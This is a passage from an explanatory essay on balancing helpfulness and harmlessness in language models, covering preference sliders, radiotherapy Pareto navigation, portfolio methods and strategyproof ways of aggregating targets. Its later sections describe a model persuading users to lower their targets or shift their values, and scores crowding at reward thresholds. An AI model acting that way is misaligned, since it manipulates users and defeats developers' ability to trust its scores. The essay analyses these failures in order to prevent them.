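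Now suppose the slider sets the level of harmlessness, and the software maximizes helpfulness at that level. Lowering harmlessness from 90 to 20 in steps of ten gives a helpfulness of 20, 36, 49, 60, 69, 77, 84 and 90. Harmlessness changes exactly as the developer asked, and the developer can see the trade-off: giving up the first ten points of harmlessness adds 16 points of helpfulness, while giving up the last ten adds only 6. The slider stops at 90 because no model can reach a higher level of harmlessness.

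A developer can build a level slider on top of a model that accepts only weights. To get an average harmlessness of 40, for example, they measure it at a weight of 0.5 and get 60, then get 33 at 0.6, 47 at 0.55 and 40 at 0.575. Each measurement requires generating new responses but not retraining the model.

### Navigation in radiotherapy

The best-tested use of such sliders is in cancer treatment. A radiation plan must deliver a high dose to the tumor and low doses to nearby organs. In ordinary planning, a specialist turns the doctor's written goals into an optimization problem, waits for the result, changes the settings and tries again until the plan is acceptable or time runs out.

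Monz, Küfer and colleagues (2007), in *Pareto navigation*, split the work into two stages. A computer first produces a set of Pareto-efficient plans, which is slow but needs no supervision. The doctor or planner then moves through mixtures of these plans in real time. When they set one criterion to a new level, the program holds it there and looks for the mixture that minimizes the largest worsening among the others. For the assistant with scores of (55, 55, 65), raising truthfulness to 70 in this way would lower the other two scores to 52.5 each.

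A second control on each criterion lets the user set a bound and immediately see how it narrows the ranges of the other criteria. If a stricter bound barely affects them, the user can tighten it further. The program never lets a bound exclude the plan on the screen, so users can't accidentally set bounds that no plan can meet. Monz and colleagues argue that bounds set this late are better informed.

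The method is fast because it only has to find the share of each stored plan in the mixture. With k criteria and m stored plans, each move requires solving a linear program with 2k + 1 constraints and k + m + 1 variables. For 6 criteria and 30 plans, that is 13 constraints and 37 variables, which takes a small fraction of a second. Optimizing a new plan from scratch took one to several minutes.

Mixing works better for radiation than for chatbots, because the patient gets a compromise between two plans, while the coin toss between A and C gives each user one extreme or the other. A half-and-half mixture of two radiation plans delivers the average of their doses at every point in the body. For the kinds of measure Monz and colleagues use, the mixture's scores are at least as good as the average of the two plans' scores.

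Several studies have compared navigation with conventional planning. In *Multicriteria optimization enables less experienced planners to efficiently produce high quality treatment*, Kierkels, Visser and colleagues (2015) had novices use navigation to plan treatments for 20 patients with head and neck cancer. The novices needed 43 minutes of hands-on time on average, against about 205 for conventional planning. Their plans also lowered the dose to the salivary gland on the side away from the tumor from 28.1 to 23.0 gray. For stomach cancer, *Multicriteria optimization achieves superior normal tissue sparing in volumetric modulated arc therapy* (2024) reports a median of 37.3 minutes of active planning with navigation, against 90.8 without it. Both kinds of plan met the clinical requirements, although navigation spread the dose slightly less evenly within the target.

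Doctors have also judged navigated plans favorably, but the evidence covers few cases. In *Maximizing dosimetric benefits of IMRT in the treatment of localized prostate cancer*, two doctors who didn't know which plan was which rated all nine navigated plans above the approved ones. These older plans came from a different company's software, as in the study by Kierkels and colleagues, so navigation may not explain the whole difference.

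*Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians* (Müller, Shih and colleagues, 2017) tested whether doctors should move the sliders themselves. The doctors took an average of 16 minutes to reach a plan for each of 12 brain tumor patients and 10 minutes for each of 10 prostate cancer patients. Two weeks later, they compared each plan, without labels, with one that specialist planners had made using the same kind of software. They preferred the planners' version in 12 cases and their own in 5, with no preference in the other 5. The difference is not statistically significant, but it gives no sign that people find their own favorite trade-off by exploring. A second doctor, who had not done any of the planning, preferred the doctors' plan in 5 prostate cases and the planners' in 3.

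The time savings also depend on what the researchers count. *Advantages and limitations of navigation-based multicriteria optimization (MCO) in selectively sparing pharyngeal* (2025) reports a mean navigation time of 27 minutes and cites earlier figures of 9 to 116 minutes, the longest of which included preparatory work. *Development and clinical deployment of an automated planning tool for prostate only* (2026) lists long computing times and a lack of training as obstacles in clinics. Plans can also get worse when the software converts them into a form the treatment machine can deliver. However, computing time is falling. *A parallel algorithm for generating Pareto-optimal radiosurgery treatment plans* (2026) describes a program that produces 441 efficient plans, one for each slider setting, in under two minutes.

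Some clinics object to navigation because they want the same standards for every patient. *A new strategy for volumetric-modulated arc therapy planning using AutoPlanning based multicriteria* (2018) supports their concern, since it reports that the results vary with the doctor's experience. Craft describes an alternative that works through goals in a fixed order of priority, with some slack. For example, if the best attainable chance of controlling the tumor is 98%, the next step requires only 97%, which leaves room to protect the lungs. Craft would let clinics choose the approach for each type of cancer. A company could similarly explore the trade-offs once to set a standard for all its AI assistants, and explore them again only for unusual uses.

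### Offering a range of language models

Training a separate language model for every slider position is expensive. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, measured the cost for helpfulness and harmlessness with Llama 2 7B. The first row covers eleven weight settings:

| Method | Models to keep | What the user supplies | GPU hours of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each setting | 11 | weights | 101.94 |
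| Rewarded soups | 2 | weights | 18.53 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1 | reward levels | 20.12 |
| MAESTRO, by Lee and colleagues | 1 | weights | 8.95 |

Rewarded soups trains one model for each value and averages their parameters in the proportions the user chooses. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, prove that the best model for a given set of weights need not be among these averages. Their own method, MOD, combines the models' predictions instead. As shown earlier, a model trained on reward Rᵢ with the usual KL penalty gives a response the probability p₀ · e^(Rᵢ/β), rescaled. Raising each model's probability to the power of its weight and multiplying the results gives

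p₀ · e^((w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …)/β)

after rescaling, which is exactly the solution for the weighted sum.

Multiplying the two models' probabilities favors responses that both are likely to give. Suppose the helpful model gives a risky answer 49% of the time, a balanced one 49% and a refusal 2%, and the harmless model has the risky and refusal percentages swapped. Choosing between the models by coin toss gives the balanced answer 49% of the time. Multiplying with equal weights gives it 71% of the time (0.49 out of 0.49 + 2 · √(0.49 · 0.02)). MOD chooses one token at a time, so it only approximates this result.

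With three values weighted equally, MOD's overall reward was 12.8% higher than that of parameter averaging. MOD needs no further training once there is a model for each value, but it has to keep all the models in memory and run each one for every token. The user can set only the weights on the values.

Other methods train a single model to follow a preference written into the prompt. In *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) write that preference as a set of weights. Each training step draws random weights, samples two responses, and trains the model to prefer the one with the higher weighted score. With two small Google models, this method gave better trade-offs than rewarded soups and Rewards-in-Context. A variant that averages separately trained models reached higher scores on each single value, but its compromises were worse.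 Running the single model takes no extra compute, whatever weights the user picks.

Rewards-in-Context is the only method in the table that lets a user ask for a level. The prompt includes a desired score for each value, and the model learns from examples of responses with those scores. The developer has to know each reward's range in advance. Responses can fall below the requested level because nothing corrects the model when they do, and because the model has few or no examples to follow when the requested combination is unreachable.

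### Which preferences to practice on

A model that accepts any set of weights on the values has to be trained on a sample of them. Lee and colleagues found that the best sample depends on which values are being balanced. Training mostly on nearly equal weights worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness. For humor and helpfulness, it gave the model a much narrower range of trade-offs, and training on lopsided weights restored the range.

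MAESTRO, a method published in October 2026, adjusts the selection of weights during training. It draws sets of weights, writes each set into a prompt such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and uses those weights to score the model's responses. It then makes the sets that scored low more likely to be drawn, draws again, and trains the model on the new draw. In the paper's tests, this matched or beat three fixed selections on both pairs of values. When asked which animals one can hunt for fun, the trained model listed some if all the weight was on helpfulness, added advice about local laws and licenses if the weights were equal, and refused if all the weight was on harmlessness.

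MAESTRO takes little compute to train partly because it makes only one pass over the data, while some rival methods use more passes or stages. MAESTRO's rule for finding neglected preferences can also flag a preference that the model already serves as well as possible. In the range of models from C to A, the best possible score is 90 with all the weight on helpfulness but only 60 with equal weights, so a model that reached both scores would still seem to neglect the second preference. MAESTRO compares responses within a batch instead of using raw scores, which removes differences in scale but not this problem. Measuring the gap to the best possible score would be more accurate, but finding that score for every set of weights takes the separate training runs that the method is meant to avoid.

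### Small portfolios with a guarantee

A third option is to keep a few separate models, chosen so that one of them is nearly the best for any weights. Kim and colleagues call their algorithm for this PALM. A model is good enough for a set of weights if

its weighted score ≥ (1 − ε) · best attainable score − δ

where the developer chooses the tolerances ε and δ. PALM avoids many training runs because the best attainable score, plotted against the weights, never rises above a straight line between two known points. In the range from C to A, suppose the developer has trained models for weights of 0, 0.5 and 1 on helpfulness, with scores of 90, 60 and 90. At a weight of 0.75, the best attainable score is at most 75, halfway between 60 and 90. Model A already scores 72.5 there, so a new model could gain very little. The same calculation for every other weight gives a loss of at most 6.7%. With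 a tolerance of 7%, these three models are enough.

In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the largest portfolios had three to six models. For a task with two values and full fine-tuning, PALM trained 6 to 13 models and selected three. For one with four values, it trained 11 or 12 and selected five, although its grid contained 14,911 sets of weights. Portfolios of the same size with evenly spaced weights generally left larger gaps, but they took fewer training runs because PALM discards some of the models it trains. When evenly spaced weights went through the same search with a similar amount of training, PALM still mostly did better.

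The guarantee covers any choice of weights but doesn't extend to target levels. A user who wants a harmlessness of at least 40 could get a helpfulness of 77 from the full range. In the portfolio, only the balanced model, with a helpfulness of 60, and C, with 20, meet this floor. Choosing at random between A and the balanced model gives an average helpfulness of 75, but harmlessness then meets the floor only on average. A developer who sets targets should therefore check the gaps between the models' levels and train another model where a gap is too wide.

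### Limits of exploration

People can look at a whole front only when it has two or three dimensions. Varying the weights in steps of 0.1 gives 11 settings for two values but 3,003 for six. Monz and colleagues warn that with more than five or six criteria, a good approximation of the front may require storing too many plans. They suggest starting with a coarse set and computing more plans in the region that interests the user. Users may also not need a slider for every objective. In the 2025 radiotherapy study, the researchers set up 15 objectives and used nine sliders. Kim and colleagues built portfolios for four of 19 reward scores. The portfolios did only moderately worse when tested on all 19, probably because many of the scores rise and fall together.

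Exploration can also keep people close to the first solution they see. The anchoring experiments described earlier suggest that they will adjust too little, and the software can make this worse. Monz and colleagues' rule measures worsening from the present position, so the same request gives different results from different starting points. Asking for a truthfulness of 70 gives (52.5, 52.5, 70) from the even mixture of A and C, but (66.7, 43.3, 70) from A alone. Developers can start from several distant points and see whether they end up near the same place. They can also repeat Müller and colleagues' test by comparing the chosen model with a rival some weeks later, without labels.

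The front may be wrong, because it consists of reward scores. When Lee and colleagues rescored existing responses with reward models not used in training, MAESTRO stayed ahead but Rewards-in-Context's results collapsed. Shi and colleagues also warn that higher rewards alone don't show that a method is better. The ends of a front deserve the most suspicion, since training pushes hardest on a single score there. Before making a position on the front a target, the developer should check it with human ratings, as for any other floor or ceiling.

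## How people and models can game targets

A company that asks its staff for targets gives them a reason to work out what it will do with their answers. Suppose a product manager states the target for helpfulness and a safety lead states the one for harmlessness. Both honestly think that 70 is good enough, and the company picks the model with the smallest total shortfall. That is B (50, 50), which leaves the manager 20 points short. The manager would rather have A (90, 20), and can get it by stating 90 instead of 70:

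| Model | Total shortfall for (70, 70) | Total for (90, 70) | Total for (90, 90) | Worst shortfall for (90, 70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 80 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| D | 48 | 68 | 88 | 44 |

The higher target adds 20 points to B's shortfall and nothing to A's, because A already scores 90. Any stated target above 80 is enough to change the result. If the safety lead responds by also stating 90, A and C tie for first and B comes third, so both people lose the compromise that their honest targets would have selected.

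Choosing by the worst shortfall makes exaggeration harder. B still wins with (90, 70), and would win with any helpfulness target below 100 if the harmlessness target stays at 70. But someone who controls both targets can also understate the one they care less about. With (90, 50), A wins because its worst shortfall is 30 and B's is 40. This is a reason to have different people set the two targets.

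People can exaggerate weights too. Suppose the company averages the weights that two people put on helpfulness and maximizes the weighted sum. One honestly says 0.6 and the other 0.3, so the average is 0.45 and C scores highest. If the first person says 0.9 instead, the average rises to 0.6 and A does.

### Why a median resists exaggeration

Suppose three people set one harmlessness floor by averaging the levels they ask for, and their ideal levels are 40, 50 and 90. If they all answer honestly, the floor is 60. The person who wants 50 can get it by asking for 20, since 40, 20 and 90 average 50. On a scale with no upper limit, the person who wants 90 could get it by asking for 180 while the other two answer honestly.

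The median of the three ideals is 50, and nobody can move it closer to their own ideal by lying. The person who wants 90 gets 50 whether they report 90 or 180, and can change the result only by reporting less than 50, which lowers it. The person who wants 40 can change it only by reporting more than 50, which raises it. Two people can't both gain by lying together either. To raise the median, someone whose ideal is 50 or less has to report a number above 50, and that person ends up further from their ideal.

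Moulin's *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (1980) showed why the median is central among rules of this kind. The result requires single-peaked preferences, meaning each person has one ideal level and likes other levels less the further they lie from it on either side. Suppose instead that someone most prefers a floor of 90, which would suit a product for children, then 40, which would suit a research tool, and likes 50 least because it would suit neither. If reporting 90 makes the median 50 and reporting 40 makes it 40, they get a result they prefer by lying.

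A company can make a median more cautious without giving anyone a reason to lie. Moulin's analysis allows it to add fixed ballots, known as phantom voters. If the real ballots are 40, 50 and 90, two phantom ballots at 80 raise the median from 50 to 80. If the real ballots are 40, 50 and 60, the same phantoms raise it only to 60, because they can never push the floor above the highest real ballot. Real people must not be able to add ballots, though. Even without phantoms, someone who voted three times for 90 against ballots of 40 and 50 would raise the median to 90.

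### When the median asks for the impossible

With several values, we can take the median for each one separately. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) covers this case for separable preferences, where a person's ideal level on one value doesn't depend on the levels of the others. But it may not be possible to reach all the medians at once.

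The three models from earlier that score (90, 90, 0), (90, 0, 90) and (0, 90, 90) are an example. A lawyer wants the first two values, a doctor wants the first and third, and a teacher wants the second and third. For each person, one of the models scores 90 on both values they want. But each value gets two ballots of 90 and one of 0, so the medians are (90, 90, 90). These add up to 270, while the scores of any mixture of the models add up to 180.

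The company then has to relax the targets, which can again give people a reason to exaggerate. Suppose it scales all three down in proportion until some mixture meets them, and the lawyer would be content with (80, 80, 0). If the lawyer reports this truthfully, the medians are (80, 80, 90), which shrink to (57.6, 57.6, 64.8). If the lawyer instead claims to want (90, 90, 0), the result is (60, 60, 60), which is better on both values the lawyer cares about.

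Voting on the three models directly would avoid impossible targets but not manipulation. According to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if a voting rule doesn't use chance and nobody can manipulate it, whatever people's preferences, then it either always follows the same person or has at most two options that can ever win. A lottery that draws one person and adopts their favourite gives nobody a reason to lie, and *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses this rule, called random dictatorship, as its main example. In the case above, the model chosen by lottery scores 60 on each value on average. But if the company draws only once, the model it gets will score zero on something two of the three people wanted.

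### Labelers who want to steer the model

People can also misreport when they compare responses instead of stating numbers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the usual training on pooled comparisons as an implicit Borda count, a voting rule in which a response scores a point for each rival it beats on each ballot. Suppose three labelers rank three responses X, Y, Z and two rank them Y, X, Z. X gets 8 points and Y gets 7. If the two who prefer Y falsely rank X last, X drops to 6 points and Y wins with 7.

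Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied labelers who each judge responses by their own weighted sum of known features. In one of their examples, the developer adds up the labelers' weights and picks the response with the highest score. Suppose the two features are helpfulness and harmlessness, measured from 0 to 100, and one response scores (50, 50) while the other scores (75, 0). One labeler cares only about helpfulness, with weights (1, 0), and the other only about harmlessness, with weights (0, 1). The weights sum to (1, 1), so the balanced response wins by 100 to 75. If the first labeler instead labels comparisons as if harmlessness were bad, with weights (1, −1), the sum becomes (1, 0) and the unbalanced response wins by 75 to 50, which gains the first labeler 25 points by their true weights and loses the second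 labeler 50.

In the worst case, one such labeler can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad. A method can prevent this entirely by giving nobody a reason to lie, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, such a method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit to k labelers. Suppose each of five labelers has a favourite response worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, and all five value a compromise response at 0.99. A method that follows one labeler's favourite has an average benefit of 0.2, about a fifth of the compromise's 0.99, and more data does not remove this loss.

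Their alternative leaves labelers a small incentive to lie. It estimates each labeler's weights and takes the median weight on each feature. Then, to allow for estimation errors, it picks the model that does best under the least favourable weights that fit the data. The most a labeler can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per labeler, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it.

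This guarantee assumes that the developer can set the average level of each feature independently. If so, the best model maximizes every feature with a positive weight and minimizes every feature with a negative weight, so there is no trade-off to settle. In the running example, helpfulness and harmlessness can't be set independently, because A reaches 90 on one and C reaches 90 on the other, but no mixture reaches 90 on both.

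A median also ignores how strongly people feel. If six of ten labelers mildly like a feature, with a weight of 0.1, and four strongly dislike it, with a weight of −1, the median weight is 0.1 but the average is −0.34. Maximizing the feature then makes the labelers worse off on average. Adding more labelers eliminates this loss only if the median of their weights approaches the average.

Other researchers propose paying labelers so that honesty earns them the most. Kleine Buening and colleagues think such payments are often impractical. A developer who can't use them can still keep each labeler's share of the comparisons small, although this doesn't help against a large group with the same agenda.

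### Floors that users cannot lower

A user who sets their own targets doesn't need to outwit anyone. They can set the harmlessness floor at zero, and if other people would bear the harm, they may have no reason to set it higher. The remedy is a limit that the developer fixes and users can only tighten:

applied floor = the higher of the user's floor and the developer's floor

If the developer sets a harmlessness floor of 50, a user who asks for 0 gets 50, and one who asks for 70 gets 70. In the continuous range of models from C to A described earlier, this floor reduces helpfulness from 90 to 69 for a user who wanted a harmlessness of 20, whether that user is a toxicologist with a legitimate question or a poisoner.

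A minimum weight doesn't give the same protection. If the developer requires a weight of at least 0.3 on harmlessness, a user can still choose weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and get A, which has a harmlessness of 20. A floor on the average over all users doesn't give the same protection either, because harmless responses can offset harmful ones. The fixed floor therefore has to apply to each response, or at least to each user.

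The large developers' published policies have this structure, although they state limits in words instead of scores. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the company's public description of how its models should behave. The Model Spec contains hard rules that neither users nor developers can override, and defaults that they can. A user can set aside the default against abuse by asking for a mocking "roast", but a hard rule prohibits the model from helping anyone make a bomb. One way to distinguish the two cases is by who could be harmed, since the roast affects only the person who asked for it. OpenAI keeps the number of hard rules small because they restrict everyone.

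Context alone can change the model's default tone, but a user has to ask explicitly before the model departs from its defaults of truthfulness or objectivity. A model that may infer a lower target from hints can rationalize adopting one.

OpenAI revised the Spec in October 2026 and kept this arrangement. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organizes the Spec around five values, including harm minimization and honesty. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found the hierarchy essentially unchanged. Users can now override the rule on controlling side effects, which they previously could not, although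 this may make little practical difference.

Anthropic publishes hard constraints for its Claude models, including a ban on giving significant help with a biological attack. A model follows such rules only as far as its training succeeds, and OpenAI acknowledges that its own models don't yet fully follow its Model Spec. Developers therefore have to test these rules with users who try to make the model break them.

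### Crowding at the threshold

Once a target is fixed, people can game it by doing just enough to pass. The best-documented case comes from English health care, where the government began publishing yearly star ratings of hospitals and ambulance services in 2001. The ratings were based mainly on targets, and managers whose organizations did badly risked dismissal. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examined the results.

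Reported performance improved. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments, but in the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did. Ambulance services had a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Before the ratings, some managed only 40%, but after this target became a key part of the ratings, even the worst reached nearly 70%. By March 2003, almost nobody in England was waiting more than a year for a planned hospital admission. In the rest of the UK, which had no such ratings, the share of people on waiting lists who had waited that long was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

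But some of the reported improvement was not real. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times. The number of responses normally falls gradually as the time increases, but the corrected records had a spike at eight minutes, which suggests that staff had changed times between eight and nine minutes to eight minutes or less. Waiting times in emergency departments also clustered at the four-hour limit, though less sharply. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were sure they could see them within four hours of entry, and some cancelled operations while officials were measuring waiting times.

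Patients' accounts help separate real gains from false ones. In 2004–05, official figures showed 96% of emergency patients leaving within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey reported leaving that quickly. The survey figure had been 69% two years earlier, so waits did get shorter, but probably by less than in the official figures.

The worst harm came from neglecting work that had no target. One hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up visits, and at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. In the studies that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7% and 33% of organizations gamed their targets. Nobody audited the data systematically, so the true share could be higher or lower.

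A weighted sum has no threshold for results to cluster around, but like a target, it doesn't protect unmeasured work. If follow-up visits have no weight, a person or model maximizing the other measures can neglect them just as easily as one meeting targets can. Bevan and Hood cite a 1991 economic model by Holmström and Milgrom in which incentives based on incomplete measures distort effort, whether there are a few good measures or many poor ones.

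Nobody seems to have measured a comparable spike in trained language models. Developers should look for one, because the incentive exists whenever training gives a response full reward at 45 and nothing extra above it. If the scores vary smoothly, about as many responses should fall between 45 and 46 as between 44 and 45. Among 100 responses in the two ranges, chance would rarely put more than 60 in the upper range, so 80 would be a clear sign that scores are crowding just above the target.

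Crowding just above the target doesn't prove gaming on its own, because training is supposed to lift failing responses over it. The developer also has to ask people whether the responses just above the target are better than those just below. If they aren't, their higher scores probably come from errors in the reward model, as in overoptimization, and the spike is more like the ambulance services' corrections than a real improvement in response times.

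Bevan and Hood recommend keeping some details of the measurement uncertain, auditing the data and making random visits. Drivers, for example, may know where a speed camera is but not whether it is switched on. A developer can make the pass mark uncertain too. If training draws it at random between 40 and 50 for each response, a score of 44 passes 40% of the time and a score of 45 passes 50%. Every extra point in that range then raises the expected reward, which removes the incentive to cluster around a single score. Random human checks on prompts that never appear in training serve the same purpose as random visits.

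Basing a new target on past results also gives people a reason to hold back, a problem known as the ratchet effect. Soviet factory directors learned to exceed the plan slightly but never by much, because a large surplus would raise the next plan. A company that sets each new floor at a percentile of its current model's scores gives its teams a similar reason to hold back improvements, especially if it judges the teams by whether they meet the floor. Using an outside standard, such as an acceptable error rate, avoids this.

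### Models that change what people ask for

A model can also close a shortfall by changing the target. Suppose a user wants a helpfulness of 70 and gets 50. The model can close the gap by improving 20 points or by persuading the user that 50 is enough. It can do the latter without planning to. If training rewards responses that satisfy users, it also makes more likely any responses that satisfy them by lowering their expectations.

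Weights create the same incentive, but with no natural stopping point. Model A has a weighted sum of 41 for a user who gives helpfulness a weight of 0.3. If A persuades the user to raise the weight to 0.7, the sum rises to 69, and at a weight of 1 it is 90. With a target, the model gains nothing from further persuasion once the user accepts what it already delivers.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes such cases with a formal model in which an AI system's actions can change a person's reward function. The person's score for the same event can then differ before and after the change, and the developer has to decide which score counts. If the latest target counts, the model can raise its score by persuading the user to change the target. If only the original target of 70 counts, the model gains nothing from persuasion, but a user who has learned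 something and sincerely wants a different level can't get it. The paper compares eight definitions of alignment and finds that each may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical.

Short conversations can shift what people say they value. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports an experiment in which people talked with a language model for at most ten minutes. Their stated priorities moved toward personal concerns by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the rating scale, compared with people who saw AI material without a conversation. If the ratings follow bell curves, this moves the average participant to about the 64th to 70th percentile of the comparison group. The shift was temporary and may come partly from the extra time people had to reflect. But a company that asks for targets at the end of such a conversation would record the shifted answer and could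 make it permanent by training a model on it. The company should ask before the conversation, or ask again some days later.

The timing of users' ratings of the model also matters. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) points out that developers usually collect preferences after a single interaction, when an AI that seeks a relationship with the user seems most attractive. Training on those ratings may favour immediate appeal over people's long-term good. The researchers also produced versions of a model that users came to like more over time. A target based on first impressions would miss these versions, so developers should also collect ratings after weeks of use.

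A model that helps someone choose targets can influence them through the options it shows. If it shows only A, C and D, the developer may take D as the best balanced model and set both floors at 46. With B on the list, the same developer might choose 50. The model can also pick the first example and the ends of the scale, which lets it use the anchoring and range effects that distort honest answers. To prevent this, separate software should generate the options and show them in random order, and the model that has to meet the targets should not be able to edit them.

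*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a cap on how much a system may change a person's preferences, both per step and in total over a period. For example, a developer might allow an assistant to change the weight a user gives helpfulness by at most 0.02 a month and 0.1 a year. Applying the cap requires knowing how much of a change the system caused. A comparison group like the one in the ten-minute experiment can show this for users on average but not for one person. The cap also does not distinguish a good argument from a manipulative one if both change the user's preferences by the same amount.

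OpenAI's new Spec addresses the problem with an instruction instead of a number. Under a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the model may point out consequences that a user has overlooked, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has made. For targets, this means a model can tell a developer that raising a harmlessness floor from 88 to 89 lowers helpfulness by 55 points, as it does with models F and G, but it has to keep the floor at 89 until the developer changes it.
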